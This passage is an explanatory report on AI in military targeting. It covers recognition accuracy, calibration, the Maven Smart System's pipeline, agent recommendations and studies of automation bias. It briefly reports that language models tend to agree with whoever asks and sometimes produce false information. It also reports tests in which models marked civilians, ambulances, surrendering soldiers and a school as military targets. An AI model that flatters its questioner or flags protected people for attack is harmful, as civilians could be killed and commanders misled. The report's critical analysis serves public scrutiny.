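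Accuracy also depends on the angle at which the radar points down. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate on new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees.

These tests don't show that software confuses tanks with buses as often, because telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder than separating armour from ordinary traffic. An army can also collect far more images than Shaya used for the angle tests, but it can't photograph every vehicle from every angle in every place it may fight. In one of Shaya's experiments, where most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9%, compared with 22% when no type had such images. The network assigned most of the unfamiliar vehicles to familiar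 types. In a war, an unfamiliar vehicle might be a new enemy launcher or a local make of ambulance.

Camouflage causes a smaller but still serious loss of accuracy. Stein and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO and Radboud University trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged. Its mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds, locates and identifies objects, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart rather than detecting them.

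The team recovered a little under half of the loss by using an image generator to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 without hurting performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Once developers have trained on the camouflage they have seen, however, the enemy is likely to change it. The ICRC warns that deceptive behaviour by an adversary can quickly make training data obsolete.

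Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which software mistakes a fake for a real target. A plastic tank may have the right shape in an ordinary photograph, so developers are turning to sensors that respond to heat and surface material. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) introduces 3,726 samples combining infrared, polarisation and multispectral images. The samples include metal and plastic versions of tanks and missile vehicles as separate classes, so software can learn to tell them apart if the sensors capture the difference. A small drone with one cheap camera doesn't collect that information.

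Recognition accuracy can vary widely between real videos, even without deliberate deception. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model, with no extra training, on vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. The average of the three would have been of very little use to a commander trying to predict the model's accuracy on the next video.

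Some headline scores don't measure the most important distinction, which is between military and civilian vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class called "vehicle", so a program could get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) sorts vehicles into heavy armour, lighter military vehicles and trucks, with no class for civilian cars. Only 14% of its videos were filmed in winter.

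There is less evidence from actual weapons. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in January 2026 a Swedish drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it without human help. The software can evidently work in snow, but one success doesn't show how often it would succeed. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous US drones she had investigated, partly because of late deliveries and disputes between offices rather than the algorithms themselves. The US Army has since tried recognition software for drones with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes the programme but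 gives no accuracy figure.

### When a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

A score of 0.9 for "tank" means a 90% chance of a tank only if the software is calibrated, that is, if about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labelled correctly. An officer will naturally read the score as a probability either way. Training a network to name objects correctly doesn't guarantee calibration. To check it, testers have to collect many objects with similar scores and count how many labels are right.

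In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, as quoted by Military Times. According to the original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had done well when looking for a single surface-to-surface missile under perfect conditions, but a subtle change in sensor angle sharply reduced its performance. If the confidence scores had fallen too, the confidence threshold would have filtered out the bad detections and the lower accuracy would have been manageable, but the scores stayed high.

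Calibration can also fail when the software works as it did in testing. Suppose half the vehicles in the test set are military, and 90% of the vehicles scoring 0.9 are military. A military vehicle is then nine times as likely as a civilian one to get that score. On the district's roads, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1. For every 9 military vehicles that score 0.9, there will be 99 civilian ones, so a vehicle with that score has only about an 8% chance of being military.

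Developers can correct for this if they know the mix of traffic, or if they have enough labelled examples from the place where the software will run. Both are hard to get in a war. Refugees may fill a road that was empty the week before, and nobody goes back to find out what most of the flagged vehicles were. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that US intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

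### A tank is not always a lawful target

Even if all these problems were solved and the software never misidentified a vehicle, recognising a tank by its appearance would not establish whether it may lawfully be attacked. That depends on who is using it, what they are doing and what is around it.

Appearance may not show whether a target is lawful. A farmer may drive an old army truck, and a militia may mount a machine gun on a civilian pickup. A soldier lying on the ground may be aiming a rifle or badly wounded. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so a soldier can stop being a lawful target from one video frame to the next while wearing the same uniform. The ICRC also notes that police officers and others may carry weapons legitimately. Fuel tanks, probably the target of the Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia, may supply an army or heat people's homes.

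The classes that developers choose can hide these differences. Self-targeting drones typically learn broad categories such as "military truck" and "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The "person" category includes riflemen, medics and children. Even finer military classes may be too coarse for targeting. Pierson points out that identifying something as a tank is often enough for analysis, but an attack may require telling a Russian T-72 from a T-90, with legal and escalation consequences if the identification is wrong.

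Appearance gives some evidence of status. A camera can detect a red cross, a white flag or raised hands, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes systems that scan for passing civilians and protective symbols and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. This use of recognition is promising because a false alarm only delays a strike. Treating the absence of a symbol as permission to strike is much less safe, since most civilians don't carry one.

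General-purpose AI models don't reliably recognise even the visible signs. In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published tests in which it asked models from several developers to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images and real satellite photographs. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The satellite photographs showed Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

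A model that marks nothing will never mark a school, so each model's rate of marking the school should be compared with its rate of marking the compound next door. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the tests assessed Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any real operation, and that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Dedicated military software might recognise ambulances better, or might have no category for them.

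The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace the human judgement that a person or object is a lawful target. It accepts that commanders may use software to inform that judgement, but says that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess the available information, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate classifier.

### People misidentify targets too

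By the 2024 figures, soldiers failed to identify a tank correctly about one time in six, and they can make far worse mistakes. Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that every input had agreed. Three sources that agree, whether people or sensors, are little more reliable than one if they share a mistake.

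Ramos thinks that software which combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite images, goes further on detection. She argues that organisations often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, and that software should make the first pass through imagery by default, with people judging what it means. Manson provides evidence that supports her view. He describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot, and says Maven began to detect people whom human screeners had not seen. Developers of self-targeting drones also claim that their software can identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot under battlefield conditions, which is plausible where jamming has reduced the pilot's video to a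 few blurred frames.

The relevant test of recognition software is whether it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work. A fair comparison would give both the same images and the same time, and would count both missed tanks and false alarms. Soldiers who identify 84% of tanks are not necessarily better than software that identifies 60%, because the soldiers may also mistake more tractors for tanks. Testers could set the software's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the soldiers did, then compare how many tanks each found.

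The test images should include the traffic, weather and camouflage found where the force expects to fight, along with ambulances, wounded soldiers and people surrendering. The test should measure how well the software identifies which objects the force may attack, as well as which are tanks. Recognising tanks is easier to score, but people also misjudge which objects they may attack, and software would have to beat their error rate.

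The number of vehicles wrongly flagged depends on how many are examined as well as on the error rate. Suppose a team of analysts examines 500 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly flags 2% of them, or 10 vehicles. Software with a quarter of that error rate, 0.5%, will wrongly flag 50 a day if it examines 10,000. The number of those that are then struck depends on the people who review them.

Software errors also repeat from one drone to the next. Ten analysts will make somewhat different mistakes, so one may catch what another missed. But if a model mistakes a particular make of farm truck for a rocket launcher, every drone running that model is liable to make the same error on the same day, and sending a second one to check will not help.

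## What does targeting software do before a person approves a strike?

Before an officer at a headquarters sees a target nomination, software recognises a vehicle, merges the sensor data, attaches records to the vehicle, ranks it against others, proposes a weapon and helps to draft the case for a strike. The officer can reject the result, but each job depends on settings that somebody chose earlier and that may never appear on the officer's screen.

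The main example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's principal targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google supplied early software but declined to renew its contract after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of users at roughly 80,000. As a decision-support system, Maven probably falls outside the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. But Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the army corps that helped develop Maven, has agreed that it is a weapons system.

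Kraus also notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Outsiders can therefore describe what Maven does but can't inspect its settings. The hidden choices discussed here are ones that the designers of any such system have to make, and they don't come from leaked details about Maven.

### From 179 feeds to one yellow box

In the covered truck example, a drone has filmed the truck, a radar satellite passed over the farm last night, and somebody has intercepted a phone call from the farmhouse. Maven first puts all this on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version in 2024, by Katrina Manson's count, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably.

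Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, software that halved the collecting time would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis. Software could therefore make targeting much faster without analysts spending less time thinking about each target.

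To merge the feeds, the software needs a rule for when two reports concern the same thing. If the rule is loose, a phone call from a farmhouse and a truck behind the barn become a single entry on the map. The software also needs rules for how long to keep old records and which feed to use when two conflict. The analyst sees the resulting symbol but not the rules used to produce it.

The analyst also cannot assume that anyone checked the data before it entered the software. Steve Feldstein, who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that much vetting takes place, because the volume is too great and the software is meant to find useful information in the noise (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026, in the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think*). Outdated records are a particular danger. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural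 Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the strike on the school at Minab as a case of old intelligence passing quickly into an operational decision.

Recognition software then draws a yellow box around the truck. The map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. A clinic that opened last month and isn't yet in the records will presumably have no blue outline, so the screen will look as if no clinic were there.

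The yellow box also doesn't show the confidence threshold that the truck had to pass, the vehicles that fell just below it, or whether the model was trained on similar terrain. An analyst would see the same kind of box either way, but Feldstein says that Maven models that succeeded 70% of the time in places like dusty Afghanistan fell below 30% in places like the forested Philippines.

The shape of the mark matters because a solid patch could cover whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the developers had to choose between a solid patch and an outline during early trials in Somalia.

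### From a box to a file

A box gives a location and a type of object. To make a case for a strike, staff also need to know whose truck it is or who is inside, and software can search phone, travel and social media records for that information. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars produced with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, follows this process step by step in a fictional story. The story doesn't depict any one country's system, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI in it.

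In the story, an army tracks every phone that enters a disused community centre. One phone sends a text message, and the software's translation includes the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The duty translator is unavailable. The software matches the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man to whom it has given a risk score of seven out of ten. It classes anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification.

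Someone drew the boundary around the community centre, chose the trigger phrase and set the cut-off score at seven. With a cut-off of eight, the software would have classified Christo as a civilian on the same evidence. The analyst can see his score of seven but not how many other residents scored the same or how many of those are actually fighters, so the analyst can infer very little from it.

The evidence behind the score is also weaker than it looks. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. A baker who delivered bread to the base might match on all three counts, and the file would then present one innocent fact as three separate pieces of evidence.

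The software then ranks the targets, and our truck goes near the top because it fits the commander's priorities. Turning those priorities into a ranking requires weights, such as how much more a supply truck matters than a radio mast and how much a target gains because it may soon disappear. A high weight on urgency will push fleeting targets to the top, and staff have the least time to check those. The length of the list is another setting, and if the screen shows only twenty targets, someone has to search for any that rank lower.

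Maven then pairs the target with a weapon. According to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS says Maven also brings information about civilians into the same interface, so an officer could compare expected harm too. Suppose one aircraft is four minutes away with a large bomb and another is eleven minutes away with a small missile. Sorting by time would put the bomb first, even though the missile would be expected to do less harm to nearby civilians. Whether the officer compares expected harm may depend on how the software sorts the options by default.

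Finally, the software puts all of this into a package for the commander. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do the work in eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* also quotes this remark. Moving detections by hand was slow and invited copying errors, but a person handled each detection several times and so had several chances to notice a mistake, such as a supposed rocket truck that was carrying a sofa.

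The format of the package can also hide uncertainty. A summary can replace a detection score of 0.6 with the words "rocket supply vehicle", and if the format has no space for other explanations, an analyst's doubts may not reach the person approving the strike.

### What the throughput figures count

Maven's reputation rests largely on a few numbers, which news reports tend to treat as measures of the same thing.

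| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 20, against more than 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell | Recent exercises, against the 2003 invasion of Iraq |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | A US Army goal |
| 267 in a day | "Points of interest" passed to Ukraine | The record day |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets the system could process | Officials' estimates |
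| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | First day of the 2026 Iran war |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Iran war |

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in 2003, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* says that AI reduced a team of 2,000 to 20, but these were two different units, one fighting a war and the other firing at practice targets twenty years later. The 20 people also had outside help from at least 21 companies, which contributed software. Maven very probably saves a great deal of labour, but the claim that it cuts staffing a hundredfold is too strong.

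The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour includes decisions not to strike. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery and builds Maven's vision models, repeated the goal in May 2025. He added that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to minutes, again in an exercise.

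GZERO Media (2026) presents Manson's figures, 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, as the number the system could process. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a second-hand account of an extract from Manson's book, says US forces were hitting that many. It credits the figures to NGA officials and gives a starting point of under 100. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official for a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. Since 100 × 10 × 5 is 5,000, the three accounts probably repeat a single estimate from an agency that helped build the system.

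"Processed" is the much more plausible reading. Klonick and colleagues report that 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 targets over the same period, nearly 15 for each one struck. This ratio doesn't show that people rejected the other 14, because 5,000 is a capacity and Maven may have processed far fewer. Planners may also have dropped targets because they lacked missiles or because two entries were the same building. Determining whether human review changed anything would require knowing how many nominations reached a reviewer and how many the reviewer rejected, and none of these figures gives either number.

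The 1,000 targets of the first day were actually struck, but it is hard to say how many of those strikes Maven made possible. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before. NPR's *Fresh Air* presenter, in a transcript copied by Stealth Edit Watch, described it as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If that comparison is of targets, US forces could already strike more than 500 in a day in 2003 without Maven, and the tenfold gain must refer to something other than strikes. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total doesn't have to be because of AI. Planners can prepare an opening attack months ahead, and the number of aircraft and missiles within range limits its size regardless of the software.

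### Agents that choose what to look for next

Computer vision software runs the same check on every image, such as whether it contains a truck. A language model can work with text and the results of other software. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the last. Maven gives its users tools to build agents. In a demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent interpreted detections from a drone's sensors and recommended what to do next.

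Manson told Bateman that language models in Maven speed up the steps around finding targets but don't find the targets themselves. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, gave a broader account, according to CSIS. He said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and develop possible courses of action. In the truck example, an agent might connect a week of rocket fire with five night-time visits to the farm, a link that a tired analyst watching a single video feed could easily miss.

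But an agent that chooses the next question also influences what evidence is collected. Suppose it starts from the theory that the truck is carrying rockets. It searches for earlier visits to the farm, looks up calls from the farmhouse and recommends that a drone follow the truck. These are sensible steps, but it doesn't check whether the village holds a furniture market on Thursdays. The officer then receives a file with several findings that fit the rocket theory and none that contradict it. The file doesn't show whether the agent looked for contrary evidence.

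When software also influences where the cameras point, the missing evidence may never have been recorded. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that would continuously present options to the people who direct its satellites, though those people would still choose. Analysts can later search footage they ignored, but only if a camera was watching the road in question.

Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, so "Is this a rocket truck?" may produce a different answer from "What is this?" They sometimes generate false information too. Manson says the US military knows about these problems but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes, according to GZERO Media. One safeguard is to have the model check its own answer before showing it, though a model that misread the evidence once may well misread it again. War on the Rocks proposes a more ambitious safeguard,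 in which a separate AI challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

The choice of model is also a setting. Maven's language features have run on Anthropic's Claude, but after a dispute over contract terms the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can run on other companies' models. Models gave widely different answers in the Vals AI tests, so replacing one with another could change the recommendations considerably without changing the interface.

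### Options that nobody sees

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the most serious loss of control happens before the commander has anything to decide. The triage trap is a pattern in which software determines which options reach the commander, who is then left to approve the only one on the screen. Automation bias, by contrast, affects how people judge the options they can see. Training people to be sceptical may help with that bias, but it doesn't show them the options the software left out.

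Targeting software can leave out other targets or other explanations of the same target. A commander may waste a missile on a supply truck because the software didn't show a rocket launcher. If the software leaves out the possibility that the truck is carrying furniture, the commander may kill a driver who has nothing to do with the war. Listing more targets would help only with the first problem.

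Commanders have never seen all the options, because human analysts also filter what reaches them. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up with that one company's images would take about 31,000 analysts. Some filtering is unavoidable, and software may well miss less than a small number of tired analysts would.

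People can sometimes recover what the software filtered out. Talbert describes an exercise in which an AI system was watching a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the system moved that camera's feed down the list, below better matches elsewhere. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. This was possible because somebody had kept the footage and the analyst had a reason to look at it. A commander with minutes to decide and one yellow box on the screen may have no such reason.

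Armies can also test a filter by checking some of what it discards. Suppose the software discards 9,700 vehicles a day and 1% of them deserve a closer look. An analyst who examines 200 chosen at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. This wouldn't correct that day's decision, but the staff would learn that the filter was making mistakes, and what kind.

Talbert mainly proposes doctrine that would require software to show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process. He would also hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and have one person find the target and another authorise the attack, who would have to give a one-sentence reason. He concedes that units under pressure will find ways round such rules, and that some of the rules make no sense when a missile is seconds away. The requirement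 to show alternatives seems the most important, because the other measures still leave people judging only what the software displays.

The military says that software sorts the information and people verify it. CNA reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the Iran war that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster. Central Command's spokesperson told Manson that the tools help to generate "points of interest". US officers had used that phrase in Ukraine for possible targets that fell just short of the legal definition of a target. Palantir says that a human always makes the final decision.

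This is a reasonable answer for targets that appear on the screen. An officer who has doubts about the truck can open the video, the radar image and the intercepted call in one place, which was much harder when they were in separate systems. Manson also told Hendrix that every piece of data carries a tag, so investigators could in principle trace how a nomination came about. Verification is much less useful for catching omissions, because carefully checking every item on a list won't reveal what is missing from it.

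People are also doing less of the checking. Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a person was involved. With Maven, according to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers replaced the person at three of these points, and the person only supervised at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike. One army officer who selected targets for artillery, and who was sceptical at first, described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That alone doesn't show that the officer had stopped checking, because a careful reviewer would also accept three good nominations in a row.

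## Do supervisors accept wrong advice from a machine?

In a war, people seldom know which target nominations were wrong, so they can't tell whether an officer who accepts every one is still checking them. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the wrong advice themselves. They have tested how people respond to it since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and more recently with soldiers.

People accept wrong advice from machines, sometimes with contrary evidence in front of them. The recent military experiments found less of this than critics of targeting software feared, and in the largest one soldiers were warier of software than of human intelligence officers. But those experiments were short, and in several of them the machine was wrong about half the time. No army would knowingly field a system that inaccurate, and people behave differently around one that is nearly always right.

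### Missed events and wrong actions

The standard experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to Aviation Today (2000), eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the flight instruments did much better than those with the computer.

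Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong recommendation. In the covered truck example, an officer who approves a strike on a furniture truck because the software labeled it a rocket truck makes a commission error. An analyst who never looks at the real launcher because the software didn't flag it makes an omission error.

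People can make a commission error without deciding to trust the machine. They may skip part of the check, explain away a conflicting reading, or look at it without taking it in.

The volunteers were students in a simple simulator, with no passengers at risk. An experiment like this also concentrates on the moments when the aid fails, so it can't show whether an aid that is nearly always right would prevent more errors than it causes over a year of use by an airline or an army.

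Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots who were used to computerised cockpits through similar failures, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing instrument readings that would have justified what they did. An officer's sincere memory of checking a target is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

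A few years later, Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the question in weapons control. She and a colleague tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect to a new target in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the tests showed a potential for automation bias.

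In another of her experiments, one person supervised several drones at once. Supervisors who were on the loop, meaning that the software went ahead unless they objected, showed automation bias. Laboratory mock-ups are good evidence that the problem can arise in targeting, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

People check a machine less when it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly sensible, because if an aid is right 99 times in 100, then 99 checks in 100 find nothing. A more reliable aid also makes fewer mistakes, so people may still accept fewer in total. But the human check is then weakest on the systems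 that an army is most likely to trust with more of the targeting chain.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind, on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised on five on-screen aircraft, with feedback, and then judged ten more that were partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each.

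After each answer most participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers varied four things at random:

- whether there was any advice at all;
- whether it came from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst";
- whether they described its source as extensively tested or as still in testing;
- whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

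A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, since good advice can correct a wrong answer. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser who is said to be well tested, and they cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

Participants were rather stubborn, given how little information they had. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design implies, the advice contradicted participants in half the rounds, regardless of their accuracy. Even if participants changed their minds only when contradicted, they gave way in only 46% of those disagreements.

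In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published a more alarming result from simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, judged from memory whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then received a machine's answer, which the researchers had generated at random. When the machine's answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell. The participants were civilians doing a deliberately hard task, and they had only a fading memory of the images to rely on. An officer who can replay the video, and has time to do so, is in a better position to check the machine's answer.

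### Were the West Point cadets better judges of AI, or of aircraft?

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets abandoned their own answer for wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

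Those percentages are low partly because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the published comparison. In roughly half of those, the advice was right, so following it could not cause an error. The researchers' statistical model uses only the rounds with wrong AI advice, and its estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

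Civilians followed the bad advice more than twice as often as West Point cadets. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training. The academy does teach its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But they were also much better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without an adviser, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. This skill may also explain the gap, because someone who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape has good grounds for rejecting bad advice, whatever they have learned about AI.

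The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. A participant who guesses every time has about a 19% chance of getting four or five right, and one whose true accuracy is 77% has nearly a one in three chance of getting three or fewer. Adjusting for such a rough measure removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest appears in the model as an effect of being a cadet.

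The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. They came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did received a tiny course bonus. Kahn and colleagues say that they can't prove that training made the difference, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

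The study's evidence that cadets have well-calibrated trust is weaker still. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' pattern as a sign of justified confidence, but they assigned the descriptions independently of accuracy, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

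The cadets couldn't have known this, and in real service a good test record ought to be some evidence that software is reliable. But the experiment measured their willingness to believe a label. If an army overstated how thoroughly it had tested its software, officers who had learned to look for test records would probably accept more of the software's mistakes.

These switching rates come from the study's text, which gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians. The tables give 14% and 23% for what appears to be the same measure, with no explanation of the difference. Cadets switched less often in both sets of figures, but only the text breaks the rates down by how the researchers described the adviser.

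Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concluded that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The high rate of aversion is probably an artefact of how they counted. They counted 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds as aversion, which is nearly 90% of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right. The count most likely includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept it.

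If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, that happened about 199 times. This would leave about 30 rounds in which they rejected a useful correction and 29 in which they accepted one. On this estimate, cadets used the AI fairly well, accepting about half of the good corrections and following bad advice much less often, which the reported 45% does not show.

### Soldiers deciding on strikes

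*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, studied a task much closer to approving an attack than identifying aircraft is. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). They compared AI with human analysts as the source of the intelligence. The study plan, in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether officers would defer to AI because it seems objective or distrust it because of its limitations.

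*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

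An experiment on a large sample of military personnel, using an interface that resembled a real one, provides the best evidence so far against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to targeting software. Lawyers and ethicists had often made this claim with no experiment on soldiers to support it.

But reviewers can be warier of software than of people and still miss many of the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that they approve 80% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 70% of those proposed by software. If they also approve 70% of the software's wrong proposals, they catch only three in ten of its mistakes.

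An officer shows good judgement, not bias, by approving fewer of the software's targets when the software is less reliable than an experienced analyst. To distinguish this from algorithm aversion, researchers would need to know how often the software and the analyst were each right.

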